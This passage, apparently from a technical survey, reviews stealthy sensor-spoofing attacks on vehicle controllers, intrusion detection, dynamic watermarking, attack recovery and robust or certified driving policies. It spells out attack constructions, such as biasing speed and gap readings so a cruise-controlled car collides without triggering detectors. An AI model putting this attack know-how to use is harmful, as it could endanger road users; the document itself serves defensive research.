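This attack works under two conditions. The system must be stable under control, so that the effect of the small jump s₀ on the imaginary system soon fades and the imaginary system behaves as if it had not been attacked. The system must also be unstable without control, so that s grows. If s grows by 10% per step, a starting difference of 0.001 becomes 13.8 after 100 steps. At that rate, making s₀ ten times smaller makes the attack harder to detect and delays the damage by only about 24 steps.

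Good control therefore makes an attack harder to detect. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (Khazraei, Pfister and Pajic, 2022) reaches the same conclusion for systems that use cameras, finding that a system is more vulnerable if it diverges faster without control and settles faster with it. The attacker must supply whole images that match the imaginary state, such as a view from the centre of the lane while the car drifts out of it.

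The cruise controller is a borderline case, because without control a speed error makes the gap error grow steadily rather than exponentially, but the construction still works. Suppose both cars are doing 30 m/s, 40 metres apart. The attacker makes the follower's speed read 0.2 m/s too low and adds an offset to the measured gap that grows by 0.2 metres every second. The readings look normal, and the controller holds the measured gap at 40 metres while the follower drives 0.2 m/s faster than the leader. The cars collide after about 200 seconds. The only irregularity is the initial 0.2 m/s jump in the speed reading, which is no larger than the sensor noise.

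What the attacker must know depends on the system. For a general nonlinear system, the main theorem assumes that the attacker knows the dynamics, the current state and the commands perfectly. For a linear system, the attacker needs only the matrices A and C, and doesn't have to know the controller, the filter or the detector. The attacker may also need to spoof only the sensors that register the unstable motion.

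A further theorem gives a weaker guarantee for attackers who have to estimate the state. Its bound on detectability counts the attacker's estimation error again at every step, so the bound loosens as the attack goes on. In simulations of a pole balanced on a cart, a large estimation error could lead to detection, and making the error ten times smaller made the attack stealthier.

Khazraei and Pajic also tested an attack based on a linear approximation of the cart and pole. By the time the pole had tilted 23°, the CUSUM detector's alarm rate had risen from its normal 0.2% of steps to only about 2%. With the full nonlinear model, they moved a simulated drone 20 metres off position in 50 seconds, but they did not test a car.

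The theorems give only sufficient conditions for a successful attack, so a car that doesn't meet them is not necessarily safe. They exclude noiseless systems, where any perturbation would be detectable in principle. They also put no limit on the size of the perturbation. Khazraei and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that a stealthy perturbation generally has to grow over time.

In the 200-second cruise attack, a 10% budget would have limited the damage even though the detector would have missed the attack entirely. The gap error would have stopped growing after about 18 seconds, when the real gap was still 36.4 metres.

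### Two studies from 2026

*Extending Adaptive Cruise Control with Machine Learning Intrusion Detection Systems*, from March 2026, calculates how far a false speed reading can push a Kalman filter. Let v* be the speed at which the current gap would no longer be a safe following distance, v̂ the previous speed estimate, and K the fraction by which the filter moves towards each reading. A single reading pushes the estimate past v* only if it exceeds

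(v* − (1 − K)v̂) / K

With K = 0.2, v̂ = 30 m/s and v* = 31 m/s, a single reading would have to exceed 35 m/s to push the estimate past v*, but five consecutive readings of 31.5 m/s would also push it past v*. The filter therefore offers little protection against the small, sustained biases that led to a collision in the paper's simulation.

The paper proposes a learned intrusion detector that monitors the car's internal network and switches the controller to emergency braking when it detects an attack. The paper proves that this prevents a collision if the detector is always right and responds within the reaction time built into the following distance, typically 1.5 to 2.5 seconds. The proof also assumes that the car never exceeds its initial speed between the start of the attack and its detection, so it doesn't cover attacks that make the car speed up before the detector responds. The detector's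 rule covers only readings that are too high, but in Tiwari's controller the dangerous readings are the ones that are too low.

When the simulations varied the detector's accuracy from 0.1 to 1, the time before a crash rose sharply once accuracy passed about 0.95. According to the paper, published detectors commonly reach 0.97 to 0.99, but those figures may not hold against an attacker who tries to avoid detection. False alarms are also a problem because the braking command stays on once it has started, so a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of normal readings would stop the car after about 100 readings on average.

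ud din, Bhatti and Ahmed (2026), in *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested an attacker designed to evade detection. Their October study removes the need for a vehicle model. The attacker records normal network traffic and trains a neural network to predict one sensor's reading from its past values and the other sensors. A second network then learns to make that reading as wrong as possible while staying close to the prediction and keeping its usual relationship to the other readings.

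In a simulated lane change at 20 km/h, the attacker falsified only the car's measured sideways position, leaving its heading and rotation readings genuine. The car went up to 2.51 metres off course and spent 3.37 seconds outside its lane corridor. The chi-squared alarm rate was 0.7% during the attack, slightly below its normal 0.9%. In a separate test that connected real network hardware to a simulated truck, the attack changed the truck's speed by up to 7.7 km/h.

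The team also tested five learned detectors, each set to flag 1% of normal samples.

| Detector | Attack samples flagged |
|---|---|
| CANet | 0.1% |
| INDRA | 0.1% |
| NeuroCAN | 24.4% |
| LSTM-GNB | 22.7% |
| CNNLSTM-GNB | 27.9% |

CANet and INDRA monitored only the falsified reading. The other three detectors also used the genuine readings, which changed as the car left its course. A detector that flags a quarter of the samples has not really missed the attack, though ud din and colleagues describe it as evading all five. If the flags were independent, such a detector would miss ten samples in a row only about 6% of the time, so a simple count of recent flags would reveal the attack quickly.

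An all-sensor attacker could remove this evidence by falsifying the other readings. The study shows how little an attacker needs to know about the vehicle, but it did not test how well the method would work if the attacker controlled every sensor.

### Adding a secret signal to the car's own actions

An attacker who falsifies every sensor may still not know exactly what the car is about to do. Dynamic watermarking makes use of this. The car adds a small random signal, the watermark, to its own steering, braking or acceleration commands and checks whether the readings respond to it. *Detecting Generalized Replay Attacks via Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking* adds the signal to the usual feedback command:

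uₜ = K x̂ₜ + eₜ

Here x̂ₜ is the estimated state, K is now the controller's gain, and eₜ is the watermark, which the car generates and keeps secret.

Suppose an attacker replaces the speed readings with a recording of earlier driving. The car's model predicts a slight rise in speed whenever the watermark eₜ is positive, but the recording doesn't show one, so over many steps the residuals become correlated with the watermark. With genuine readings, the average product of the residual and the earlier watermark tends to zero. The car also checks that the residuals are no larger overall than normal noise would produce.

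*Dynamic Watermarking for General LTI Systems* (Hespanhol and colleagues, 2017) extends the method to linear systems whose sensors do not measure the full state. For the attacks in its model, the guarantee is that any attack that passes the tests indefinitely has zero average power:

(1/N) Σ ‖δₜ‖² → 0 as N → ∞

This guarantee concerns the long run. A ten-second attack of any size also has zero average power over an endless drive, so the paper converts the tests into statistical ones for limited data. How long these tests take depends on the strength of the watermark.

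This rough calculation assumes that the car responds to commands immediately, that its sensors report ten times a second, and that the normal residuals have standard deviations of 0.2 m/s for speed and 0.1 m/s² for acceleration. The table shows how long the average correlation takes to reach three times its usual random variation when calculated from only the reading that follows each watermark value.

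| Watermark strength | Sensor | Replayed readings | Readings 10% too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m/s² | Speed | 6 minutes | 10 hours |
| 0.5 m/s² | Speed | 14 seconds | 24 minutes |
| 0.1 m/s² | Accelerometer | 1 second | 90 seconds |

A stronger watermark detects attacks much faster, but passengers would feel random accelerations of 0.5 m/s², and the car would follow its intended speed less precisely. A 10% bias takes 100 times as long to detect as a replay because the readings still contain 90% of the expected response. The check can still detect this bias when it is uniform across the sensors, which no comparison between them could do.

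The method also depends on an accurate model of the car and its noise. In a simulation of an autonomous vehicle, Hespanhol and colleagues found that poorly designed tests could not distinguish an attack from wind. Including the wind in the vehicle model solved this. *Detecting Generalized Replay Attacks via Time-Varying Dynamic Watermarking* (2019) covers systems whose dynamics change over time, but assumes Gaussian noise that is independent of the watermark. *Covariance-Robust Dynamic Watermarking* (2020) allows the amount of sensor noise to be unknown or change slowly.

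Keeping the watermark secret is just as important, because an attacker who can read the commands on the car's internal network can add the expected response to the false readings. The watermark therefore works better against attackers outside the car than against malicious software with access to both the sensors and the commands.

Some attacks pass the test even when the attacker does not know the watermark. Khazraei and Pajic's linear attack subtracts C sₜ from the genuine readings. Because sₜ does not depend on the car's commands, the genuine response to the watermark remains in the readings. The attack's perturbation grows without limit, so the zero-power guarantee cannot cover it.

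A constant offset leaves the response intact too, and it can fit within a percentage budget. The earlier attack on the cruise controller, for example, made both speeds read 10% too low and the gap 10% too long, which reduced the true gap at 30 m/s from 40 metres to 33.6. If the attacker introduces these errors gradually and then holds them constant, the readings agree with one another, with the model's predictions and with the watermark, so none of the checks described here would raise an alarm.

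## Recovery when few or no sensors can be trusted

After detecting an attack, a car's software still needs some basis for steering and braking, and at 30 m/s the car travels 30 metres in the first second. *Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviews 30 papers on this problem and notes that far more research deals with detection. It defines recovery as bringing a system back to a chosen physical state, such as a car parked on the hard shoulder.

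### What each response requires

The simplest response is to ignore the false sensors and drive using the others. In one scheme that Lu and colleagues describe, a car on a straight road compares its four wheel-speed sensors and gives less weight, or none, to any that disagree with the rest. Different types of sensors can also replace each other, since a camera, a radar and a LiDAR can all provide the distance to an obstacle. *Self-Healing Hybrid Control as a Proxy for Detection and Mitigation* (2025) uses several controllers that give the same commands in normal driving but rely on different sets of sensors, so the car can switch away from a controller whose sensors are compromised. These methods need spare sensors, and if false readings can take any value, the methods work only when fewer than half of the sensors are false.

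The software can also replace the false readings with predictions from a model of the car's motion. If a car is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s², the model predicts that one second later it will be 19 metres further on and travelling at 18 m/s. This works with any number of false sensors, but the prediction needs a genuine starting point. Many systems therefore store recent states while there is no alarm. After an alarm, the software goes back to the last trusted state and uses the recorded commands to calculate where the car should be now.

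Some systems then hand control to a separate recovery controller. It searches for a sequence of commands that keeps every predicted state safe and ends in the target state, such as being stopped on the hard shoulder.

| Response | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Ignore the false sensors | The car knows which sensors are false, and the others are enough to determine its state |
| Replace false readings with predictions | An accurate model and a genuine starting state |
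| Return to a stored state and predict from there | An accurate model and an attack-free period before the alarm |
| Stop | A clear road and a good enough estimate of position and heading until the car is stationary |

### Diagnosis and recovery in DeLorean

*Diagnosis-guided Attack Recovery for Securing Robotic Vehicles from Sensor Deception Attacks* combines these methods in a system called DeLorean and tests it on drones and small ground rovers, not on cars.

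DeLorean stores the vehicle's states in windows of 15 to 18.5 seconds, depending on the vehicle. When an alarm is triggered, it discards the current window, which may contain false data, and uses the previous one. The developers made the windows long enough for a stealthy attack to trigger an alarm within a single window. A persistent bias in GPS alone took the longest to detect, 15 to 18 seconds. When they biased every sensor, the alarm came in under 3.3 seconds, probably because the false readings were inconsistent with one another.

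DeLorean then identifies the spoofed sensors by checking how much each estimated quantity, such as position or heading, changes between successive time steps. If the change exceeds a threshold in two successive comparisons, DeLorean treats the sensor that supplies that quantity as spoofed. The threshold is the median change in attack-free driving plus three standard deviations. Finally, DeLorean combines live readings from the trusted sensors with predictions for the others and passes the result to a recovery controller.

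The developers had no equipment for physical spoofing, so they added the following biases in software, to any combination of the five sensor types.

| Sensor | Bias |
|---|---|
| GPS | 5–50 m |
| Gyroscope | 0.5–9.47 rad |
| Accelerometer | 0.5–6.2 (printed as rad/s², presumably m/s²) |
| Magnetometer | 180° |
| Barometer | 0.1 kPa, or about 8 m of altitude |

These are absolute budgets, and most are large. The magnetometer bias, for instance, makes the vehicle appear to face backwards.

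### The cost of assuming that every sensor is false

Earlier recovery systems of this kind ignored all the sensors after any alarm. DeLorean's developers argue that when only some sensors give false readings, this makes recovery too cautious or too aggressive because the vehicle discards genuine readings it could have used.

In a test on a real drone with false GPS and accelerometer readings, the worst-case method wrongly calculated that the drone was still below its target height of 10 metres and made it climb to 18 metres. The drone later landed 15 metres from its destination. In a similar test with DeLorean, the drone stayed within 1.5 metres of its planned path during take-off and landed at its destination.

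The next table shows the simulation results. PID-Piper is an older system that uses a learned model to correct the vehicle's commands. Delay is the increase in mission time.

| False sensor types | Success, PID-Piper | Success, worst-case method | Success, DeLorean | Delay, worst-case method | Delay, DeLorean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 90% | 100% | 14.5% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 20% | 84% | 100% | 14.7% | 3.7% |
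| 3 | 0% | 84% | 100% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| 4 | 0% | 82% | 88% | 12.4% | 10.3% |
| 5 | 0% | 82% | 82% | 12.6% | 12.6% |

The results support the developers' argument, but also show that assuming too few false sensors is worse than assuming too many. The worst-case method was slower and succeeded somewhat less often than DeLorean. PID-Piper, which worked perfectly with one false sensor type, crashed in every run with three or more.

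When all five sensor types give false readings, DeLorean has no live readings to use, so it does exactly what the worst-case method does. In tests on four real vehicles, it succeeded 100% of the time with up to three sensor types giving false readings and 80% of the time with all five, and no vehicle crashed.

These success rates are weak evidence of how well recovery would work in cars. The tests assumed a path without obstacles and counted a mission as successful if the vehicle ended within 10 metres of its destination. A car 10 metres off to one side could be several lanes away.

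### Sensors that become false in turn

An attacker may also switch from one sensor to another. In *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks*, Andersson and Dán (2026) update the probability that each sensor's readings are false as alarms arrive. If the probability for a sensor is close to 50%, their controller can make a deliberate movement to find out more. It predicts the readings with and without the suspect sensor, then chooses a command that makes the two predictions differ strongly and is safe under both. Dynamic watermarking also adds movements to expose false readings, but those movements are random.

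Andersson and Dán tested their method in a simulation of a pole balanced on a cart, with a wheel sensor, a camera and an IMU. In the hardest scenario, the attacker falsified all three sensors one after another over four seconds. Their method failed less often than the alternatives, all of which dropped the pole in all 50 runs of the longer attacks. One alternative, which ignored all the sensors and relied on prediction, failed even though the researchers supplied the time the attack ended.

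This scenario includes attacks on every sensor, but some readings are always genuine, so recovery is much easier than in an all-sensor attack. The method also went back to trusting sensors once the attack on them ended, which it could not do under a persistent attack.

### Methods that need most sensors to be genuine

*SpecGuard* (Dash, Chan and Pattabiraman, 2024) assumes the opposite of the worst-case method. Its attacker falsifies only one sensor, because interfering with several on a moving vehicle is difficult. The paper also excludes the LiDAR, radar and camera-projection attacks that researchers have developed against cars.

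SpecGuard uses DeLorean's method to estimate the vehicle's state, then lets a trained policy choose the commands. Training rewards the policy for obeying rules, such as staying at least 5 metres from obstacles and inside a permitted area. The reward falls gradually as the vehicle approaches an obstacle, so the policy learns to turn away early.

In simulated surroundings that included city streets and obstacles, SpecGuard recovered in 92.1% of missions with obvious attacks and 90.4% with stealthy ones, compared with about 46% and 43% for DeLorean. Success now meant reaching the destination to within 5 metres. In the tests with obvious attacks, 81% of DeLorean's failures ended in a collision, while SpecGuard had no collisions. Recovery therefore required a controller that took the surroundings into account, as well as a fairly accurate estimate of the vehicle's state. SpecGuard also succeeded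 in 18 of 20 missions on a real drone and all 20 on a small rover.

A different approach is to prove that the vehicle will probably stay safe. *Barrier Certificate based Safe Control for LiDAR-based Systems* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) does this for attacks on several sensors, provided the remaining sensors are enough to determine the vehicle's state. It also assumes that LiDAR spoofing affects only a narrow sector of about 8 degrees, which would not hold under the 80-degree attack described earlier.

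The vehicle makes several estimates of its position, each from a different set of sensors. If the estimates lead to conflicting commands, it uses a stored map to calculate what the LiDAR should detect from each estimated position. It rejects the estimates that do not match the actual scan, and it can leave out one sector of the scan in case that sector has been spoofed.

The proof uses a function B of the vehicle's state, called a barrier certificate. B is at most γ in the safe starting states and at least 1 in the unsafe ones, and its expected value rises by at most c per time step. The probability of staying safe for T steps is then at least

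1 − γ − cT

For example, with γ = 0.01 and c = 0.0001, the guarantee is 98% for 100 steps but only 89% for 1,000. At ten steps a second, it falls to zero after 16.5 minutes, though the vehicle may still be safe.

The test used a simulated delivery drone with a LiDAR and two inertial navigation units. The attacker shifted one unit's position estimate by 20 metres and, in a second scenario, also added a false obstacle to the LiDAR scan. The method identified the genuine unit both times. If the attacker had spoofed both units, the drone would have had no correct estimate to choose.

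*Safety of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2024) covers the case where the readings fit several possible states and the car needs an action that is safe in all of them. Its safety guarantee holds even if the estimation error could be unbounded, but it still requires an upper limit on the number of attacked sensors.

### How predictions drift

When every sensor is false, prediction is the only method so far that still works, and it gets worse the longer the attack lasts. If the model's acceleration is wrong by a constant a, then after t seconds the speed is wrong by at and the position by

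½at²

An unnoticed slope of 1% makes the acceleration wrong by about 0.1 m/s². The position error is 5 metres after 10 seconds, as in the earlier IMU example, and grows to 45 metres after 30 seconds, when the speed is also wrong by 3 m/s.

The next table applies this to a car stopping from 30 m/s without sensors. The last column shows how far to the side the car ends up if its heading is off by 1°.

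| Planned braking | Time to stop | Distance | Error along the road | Sideways error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 5 s | 75 m | 1.3 m | 1.3 m |
| 3 m/s² | 10 s | 150 m | 5 m | 2.6 m |
| 1 m/s² | 30 s | 450 m | 45 m | 7.9 m |

Prediction can therefore support a short stop, but not continued driving. Even a short stop needs an accurate heading. As noted earlier, a sideways error of 0.74 metres can take a car out of a motorway lane, so the hardest stop in the table stays in lane only if the heading error is less than about 0.6°. Harder braking reduces the drift but makes a collision from behind more likely.

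The drift also begins at the last trusted state, which may be well before the alarm. If a car had to go back 15 seconds, as DeLorean sometimes does, its estimated position could already be wrong by 11 metres when recovery began. Ten more seconds of braking would bring the error to 31 metres. A longer storage window allows more time to detect a slow attack, but the prediction may then have to start from an older state.

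A few genuine sensors make a large difference. In *Mobile Robot Localization* (2024), a robot lost all its position sources for 130 seconds and travelled about 70 metres using its motion sensors. It drifted by 5.3 metres, or 0.35 metres if it had used the earlier position data to calibrate its model. *BEV-ODOM2* (2025) used a camera to estimate motion and kept the estimated position within the vehicle's path during 10 seconds without satellite positioning on nearly all the suburban and urban road segments tested. In *Wheel-GINS* (2025), position errors kept growing between 30 and 120 seconds into an outage, even with genuine inertial data.

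The car's model also cannot predict what other drivers will do. If the car ahead starts braking at 5 m/s² and the follower has no genuine reading of the gap, the predicted gap will be 10 metres too long after two seconds.

If the attacker can change readings by only a small percentage, the false readings may be more useful than predictions. A 10% limit allows an error of 4 metres in a 40-metre gap. With an acceleration error of 0.1 m/s², the prediction is off by more than that after about nine seconds, even if the car ahead drives exactly as expected. A car that knows the attacker's limit should therefore keep using the readings and leave a larger safety margin. Ignoring every sensor makes more sense when the false readings could be wrong by any amount.

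### Driving cautiously on unreliable readings

A car can also limit how strongly it reacts to suspicious readings. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (December 2025), Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl tested three such safeguards on simulated cars. They altered the perception software's list of detected objects instead of reproducing physical attacks.

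Without the safeguards, hiding the car ahead for more than 0.4 seconds caused a collision in 27.3% of motorway runs. A phantom obstacle triggered emergency braking in 41.8%. Making distances read 20% too long delayed braking by half a second on average, and in 18.7% of those runs the car came within one second of a collision at its current closing speed.

One safeguard requires an obstacle to appear in three consecutive frames before the car makes an emergency stop. This reduced false emergency braking by 63.7%. Another limits how quickly the braking force can change, which reduced jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) by 41.2%. The third slows the car when detections become unstable. It reduced the collision rate for hidden vehicles from 27.3% to 9.4% but made journeys 6.8% longer. Together, the three safeguards reduced collisions across all scenarios by 68.9% and false emergency braking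 by 54.1%.

These safeguards do not need to identify the false sensor or even detect an attack, but they can delay a necessary emergency stop. At ten frames a second, waiting from the first frame to the third takes 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 30 m/s travels 6 metres.

The safeguards are also weakest against persistent attacks. A phantom that lasts for three frames can still trigger emergency braking, and Ganiuly and colleagues acknowledge that the safeguards cannot fully compensate when a real vehicle stays hidden for a long time. A steady 20% error in distance could escape all three safeguards, because the obstacle appears in every frame and its apparent distance changes smoothly. The study measured the harm from this error but did not separately report how well the safeguards reduced it.

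## Training and certifying driving policies against bounded sensor error

A steady 20% error in distance may trigger no alarm and get past safeguards against sudden changes, so the driving policy itself has to tolerate it. Engineers can train a policy on false readings until it drives well despite them. This method works in complicated traffic but offers no guarantee against attacks left out of training. Engineers can also calculate a certificate, a mathematical guarantee that covers every error within a given bound, including errors from attacks nobody has thought of. The certificate often becomes too weak to be useful when the bound is large or the drive is long.

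### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training alternates between an attacker and a driving policy. The attacker searches for false readings within its budget that make the current policy drive badly. The policy then trains on those readings and improves, and the attacker searches for new weaknesses. The car and the attacker in the 2018 experiment with four speed sources learned this way.

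If c is the cost of each step, such as 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, the objective is

min over π, max over δ, of E[Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, π(yₜ + δₜ))], with |δᵢ(t)| ≤ bᵢ(t)

The inner maximization finds the worst-case attack on a given policy π, and the outer minimization finds the policy whose worst case is least severe.

If the reward only penalized collisions, a car could avoid every penalty by never moving, so Fan and colleagues also reward speed. At each step, the car earns its speed divided by the maximum speed, minus 1 if it collides. The attacker earns a reward only for collisions, so it gains nothing by keeping the car stationary.

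Training also only approximates the inner maximum, using whatever attacks a gradient search or a learned attacker can find, so a policy may learn to resist those attacks and remain vulnerable to stronger ones. The objective does not reward the policy for tolerating errors beyond the training budget.

### Training against attacks at every step

IGCARL (Fan and colleagues, October 2025) trains driving policies against an attacker who plans over many steps. Like the attacker in *Less is More*, this attacker picks a target acceleration for the car, then computes false readings that lead the policy to choose that acceleration. In one test drive, policies trained by other methods collided around steps 15 to 20, after small changes to their actions had gradually put the car in danger.

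IGCARL trains the policy under two constraints. Given genuine readings, the policy must choose actions that the attacker's network rates as unlikely to end in a collision. Its response to a false reading must also stay close to its response to the genuine one. A policy that ignored its readings would satisfy this second constraint, so the constraint is useful only together with the driving reward and the collision constraint.

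Each evaluation consisted of 200 drives in the SUMO traffic simulator, in which the car had to turn left across traffic. The table gives the share of drives in which the car completed the turn without a collision. DARRL is an earlier method that trains against one-step attacks.

| Policy | No attack | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | 100% | 99.2% | 35.4% | 6.5% |
| FNI-RL | 100% | 90.4% | 50.3% | 7.0% |
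| DARRL | 98.5% | 97.4% | 57.3% | 68.2% |
| IGCARL | 100% | 96.0% | 74.5% | 87.2% |

The paper's headline gain of at least 27.9% is IGCARL's relative improvement over DARRL at ε = 0.05, or 19 percentage points. At ε = 0.01, IGCARL did slightly worse than both DARRL and ordinary SAC. Without an attack, it drove only about 4% slower than SAC.

IGCARL and DARRL both did better at ε = 0.05 than at 0.03, although a larger budget cannot weaken the best possible attacker. If the policies were the same at both budgets, the attacker at 0.05 was not the best possible. If a new policy was trained for each budget, differences in training could explain the result. IGCARL had also trained against the same kind of attacker used in the tests, which probably gave it an advantage over the other methods.

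A policy's sensitivity to small errors is a poor measure of its safety. Fan and colleagues perturbed single readings and measured how much each policy's action changed. TD3 seemed the most stable of the older methods in this test, yet it completed only 5.3% of turns against the multi-step attacker at ε = 0.05.

### Training against rare attacks

*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (January 2026) proposes criticality-aware robust reinforcement learning (CARRL). CARRL trains the policy against the attacker described earlier, who has only five attacks per drive, to concentrate training where failures happen.

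Rare attacks produce few training examples, so CARRL stores these examples separately and draws half of each training batch from them. It also requires the policy to respond similarly to genuine and false readings, but checks this only at attacked steps. The two readings are identical at all other steps, so including those steps would make the average difference misleadingly small.

At ε = 0.05, CARRL completed 95.6% of left turns, compared with 48.2% for the best of the other methods. The paper reports that CARRL reduces collisions by at least 22.66%. This figure is the difference in percentage points at ε = 0.07, where CARRL's collision rate was 38.67% and the best alternative's was 61.33%. Without an attack, CARRL drove at about 11 m/s while the other policies averaged nearly 13 m/s, so some of its advantage may come from slower driving.

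The team also trained a version of CARRL against an attacker who interfered at every step. This version did worse than the original when attacks were rare or absent. When both faced continuous attacks, the original had 26.83% fewer collisions but also completed 6.5% fewer turns. More of its drives must therefore have ended without a collision but with the turn unfinished, which is safer but still a failure.

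In theory, a policy trained against the best persistent attacker should also withstand rare attacks, but the comparison shows that training does not guarantee this in practice. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* attributes this to the lack of genuine readings when training against persistent attacks. IGCARL's policy was trained against an attacker that could interfere at every step, yet it still completed every turn when it was not under attack, which suggests that the problem is avoidable. The constraint on the policy's behaviour with genuine readings probably helped.

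A designer who expects persistent attacks can therefore train against them, but should include genuine readings in training and also test the policy against rare attacks. Neither paper compares the two methods directly, so it is unclear which is better. Their results also cannot be compared across papers, because DARRL completed 98.5% of unattacked turns in one and 81.7% in the other, although both used a left turn in SUMO. Neither paper tests a constant percentage bias on every reading.

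### Filtering the readings

Some defences leave the policy unchanged and try to clean its inputs. Demontis and colleagues call this sanitisation and list it separately from ensembles, which combine several defences. Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025) do both in *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, passing each set of readings through three filters and giving the policy the average of the results.

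One filter adds small random noise to disrupt the attacker's pattern. The second is an autoencoder, a network that compresses the readings and reconstructs them in the form it learned from normal driving. The third uses principal component analysis, which keeps the main patterns in the data and discards the rest.

The table gives collision rates in two simulated driving tasks under a one-step gradient attack (FGSM).

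| Readings | Motorway | Merging |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3% | 1% |
| Attack, no filter | 50% | 69% |
| Attack, best single filter | 24% | 39% |
| Attack, average of all three | 9% | 2% |

These results are impressive for a method that requires no retraining, but the attack was easy to defend against. Mohan and colleagues calculated the false readings as if the filters did not exist, whereas a real attacker could take the filters into account.

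The average is also weak against constant biases. Adding random noise leaves a bias unchanged on average, so a third of it would remain even if the other two filters removed it completely. They may not remove it at all if the biased readings look like normal driving, as when a car 40 metres ahead appears to be 44 metres ahead.

### Certifying a single decision

Everett and colleagues certify a network that scores each available action by how well it is likely to turn out. Suppose a car receives a distance of 40 metres and assumes the sensor error is at most 10% of the true distance. The true distance is then between 36.4 and 44.4 metres, and the method uses this range to calculate a range of scores for each action.

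| Action | Score at 40 m | Guaranteed range |
|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.8 | 0.2 to 0.9 |
| Brake | 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.7 |

An ordinary policy would keep its speed because 0.8 is the higher score. The certified policy brakes because braking has the better worst case. The certificate also guarantees that braking scores at most 0.4 below the best action, whatever the true distance is, because no action can score above 0.9 and braking scores at least 0.5.

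The straight-line bounds described earlier usually make the calculated ranges wider than the real ones. Suppose a unit passes on positive inputs and replaces negative ones with zero, and its input x is between −1 and 3. The lower bound on its output is then the line 0.75x, and the upper bound is 0.75(x + 1). At x = −1, the true output is 0, but the lower bound is −0.75. A larger budget leaves more units with input ranges that include both negative and positive values, and the extra width builds up from layer to layer.

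Everett and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting another moving agent. Assuming a small error in the other agent's position reduced collisions under attack and raised the robot's reward. Once the assumed error exceeded about 0.2, the reward dropped sharply. At 2.0, the robot moved away and never reached its goal.

This was partly because extreme caution led the robot into situations unlike those in its training, where the network's scores were unreliable. The certificate depends on these scores being correct. If the network wrongly gives a dangerous action a high score across the whole range, the method will certify that action. The experiment allowed errors only in the other agent's position. Allowing them in every input would widen the ranges further.

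Driving policies for real cars output continuous braking and steering commands, so almost any false reading will change the command slightly. For such policies, *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (2020) instead limits how much the command can change. The paper notes that certifying the total reward of a run is harder because it also requires a bound on how each altered action affects the reward.

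### Certificates based on random noise

*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to the readings thousands of times and averages each action's score. The averages change only gradually as the readings change, so an attacker needs an error of at least a certain size to alter the decision.

If the scores are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and the two highest averages are p₁ and p₂, the decision cannot change as long as the perturbation's Euclidean length is below

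r = (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With p₁ = 0.8, p₂ = 0.4 and σ = 0.1, r is about 0.055. If an attacker shifts twenty readings equally, the guarantee covers shifts of only about 0.012 per reading.

More noise makes the scores change more gradually, but it also brings them closer together, so too much noise shrinks the certified range. The averages are estimated from random samples, so the guarantee holds only at a chosen confidence level. In Wu and colleagues' experiments, running the network on 10,000 samples took 2 to 9 seconds, far too long for a car that makes ten decisions a second.

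The guarantee also applies only to a policy that uses the noisy averages. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), smoothing reduced the success rate without attacks to about 65%. The deployed policy therefore runs without smoothing and has no certificate. The certificate serves only as a check on how smoothly the trained policy behaves.

Wu and colleagues extend the method to a whole run in which the attacker perturbs every step. With a perturbation of length up to ε at each of H steps, the median reward under attack is at least as high as a certain percentile of the rewards without an attack. That percentile is

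Φ(−ε√H/σ)

For ε = 0.01, σ = 0.1 and ten steps a second, the guaranteed lower bound on the median result under attack is the 16th percentile of results without an attack for a ten-second drive, the 2.3rd for 40 seconds and the 0.13th for 90 seconds. The guarantee for a long persistent attack is therefore little better than the worst result the car would get by chance. Half of the attacked drives could be worse still, because the guarantee covers only the median.

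Another version of the method searches every sequence of actions that the attacker could cause. This gives a guaranteed minimum reward, but it works only when the simulation has no randomness, and some calculations took four to five days. On a simulated motorway, some policies earned much more under attack than their certified minimum, so either the certificates were too pessimistic or the attacks were too weak.

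A guaranteed minimum reward does not necessarily rule out a crash. In the earlier example, a car earns 1 point a second and loses 20 for a collision, so a crash at the end of a 100-second drive still leaves it with 80 points. A guaranteed minimum of 80 points or less therefore does not rule out that crash.

Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, address this partly by giving bad outcomes more weight. If R is the total reward, they certify

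(1/β) log E[exp(βR)], with β < 0

Suppose one policy scores 100 in 90% of drives and 0 in the rest, while another always scores 80. The first has the higher average, at 90. With β = −0.05, its value drops to about 45 while the second policy's stays at 80, so the second is better.

Li and colleagues found that training policies to be somewhat risk-averse generally raised the certified limit, especially for large budgets, but too much risk aversion made the policies overcautious and lowered the limit. They tested the policies on standard control tasks and a machine-replacement problem, not on driving.

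Their perturbation budget covers the whole run instead of each step. With a total Euclidean budget of 0.1, an attacker could use all of it in one step, 0.01 at each of 100 steps, or 0.001 at each of 10,000. Such a budget suits brief attacks better than persistent ones, because covering a persistent attack of constant strength would require a total that grows with the length of the drive.

### How errors add up over a drive

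A guarantee for a long drive is easier to obtain if the car keeps correcting earlier errors. Let Eₜ be the largest possible distance, after t steps, between the car's position and where it would have been without the attack. If false readings can add at most b metres at each step and the closed loop keeps a share ρ of the existing error, then

Eₜ₊₁ = ρEₜ + b

Starting from zero, this gives

Eₜ = b(1 + ρ + ρ² + … + ρᵗ⁻¹)

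When ρ is less than 1, the sum never exceeds b/(1 − ρ). The table shows the bound for b = 0.2 metres.

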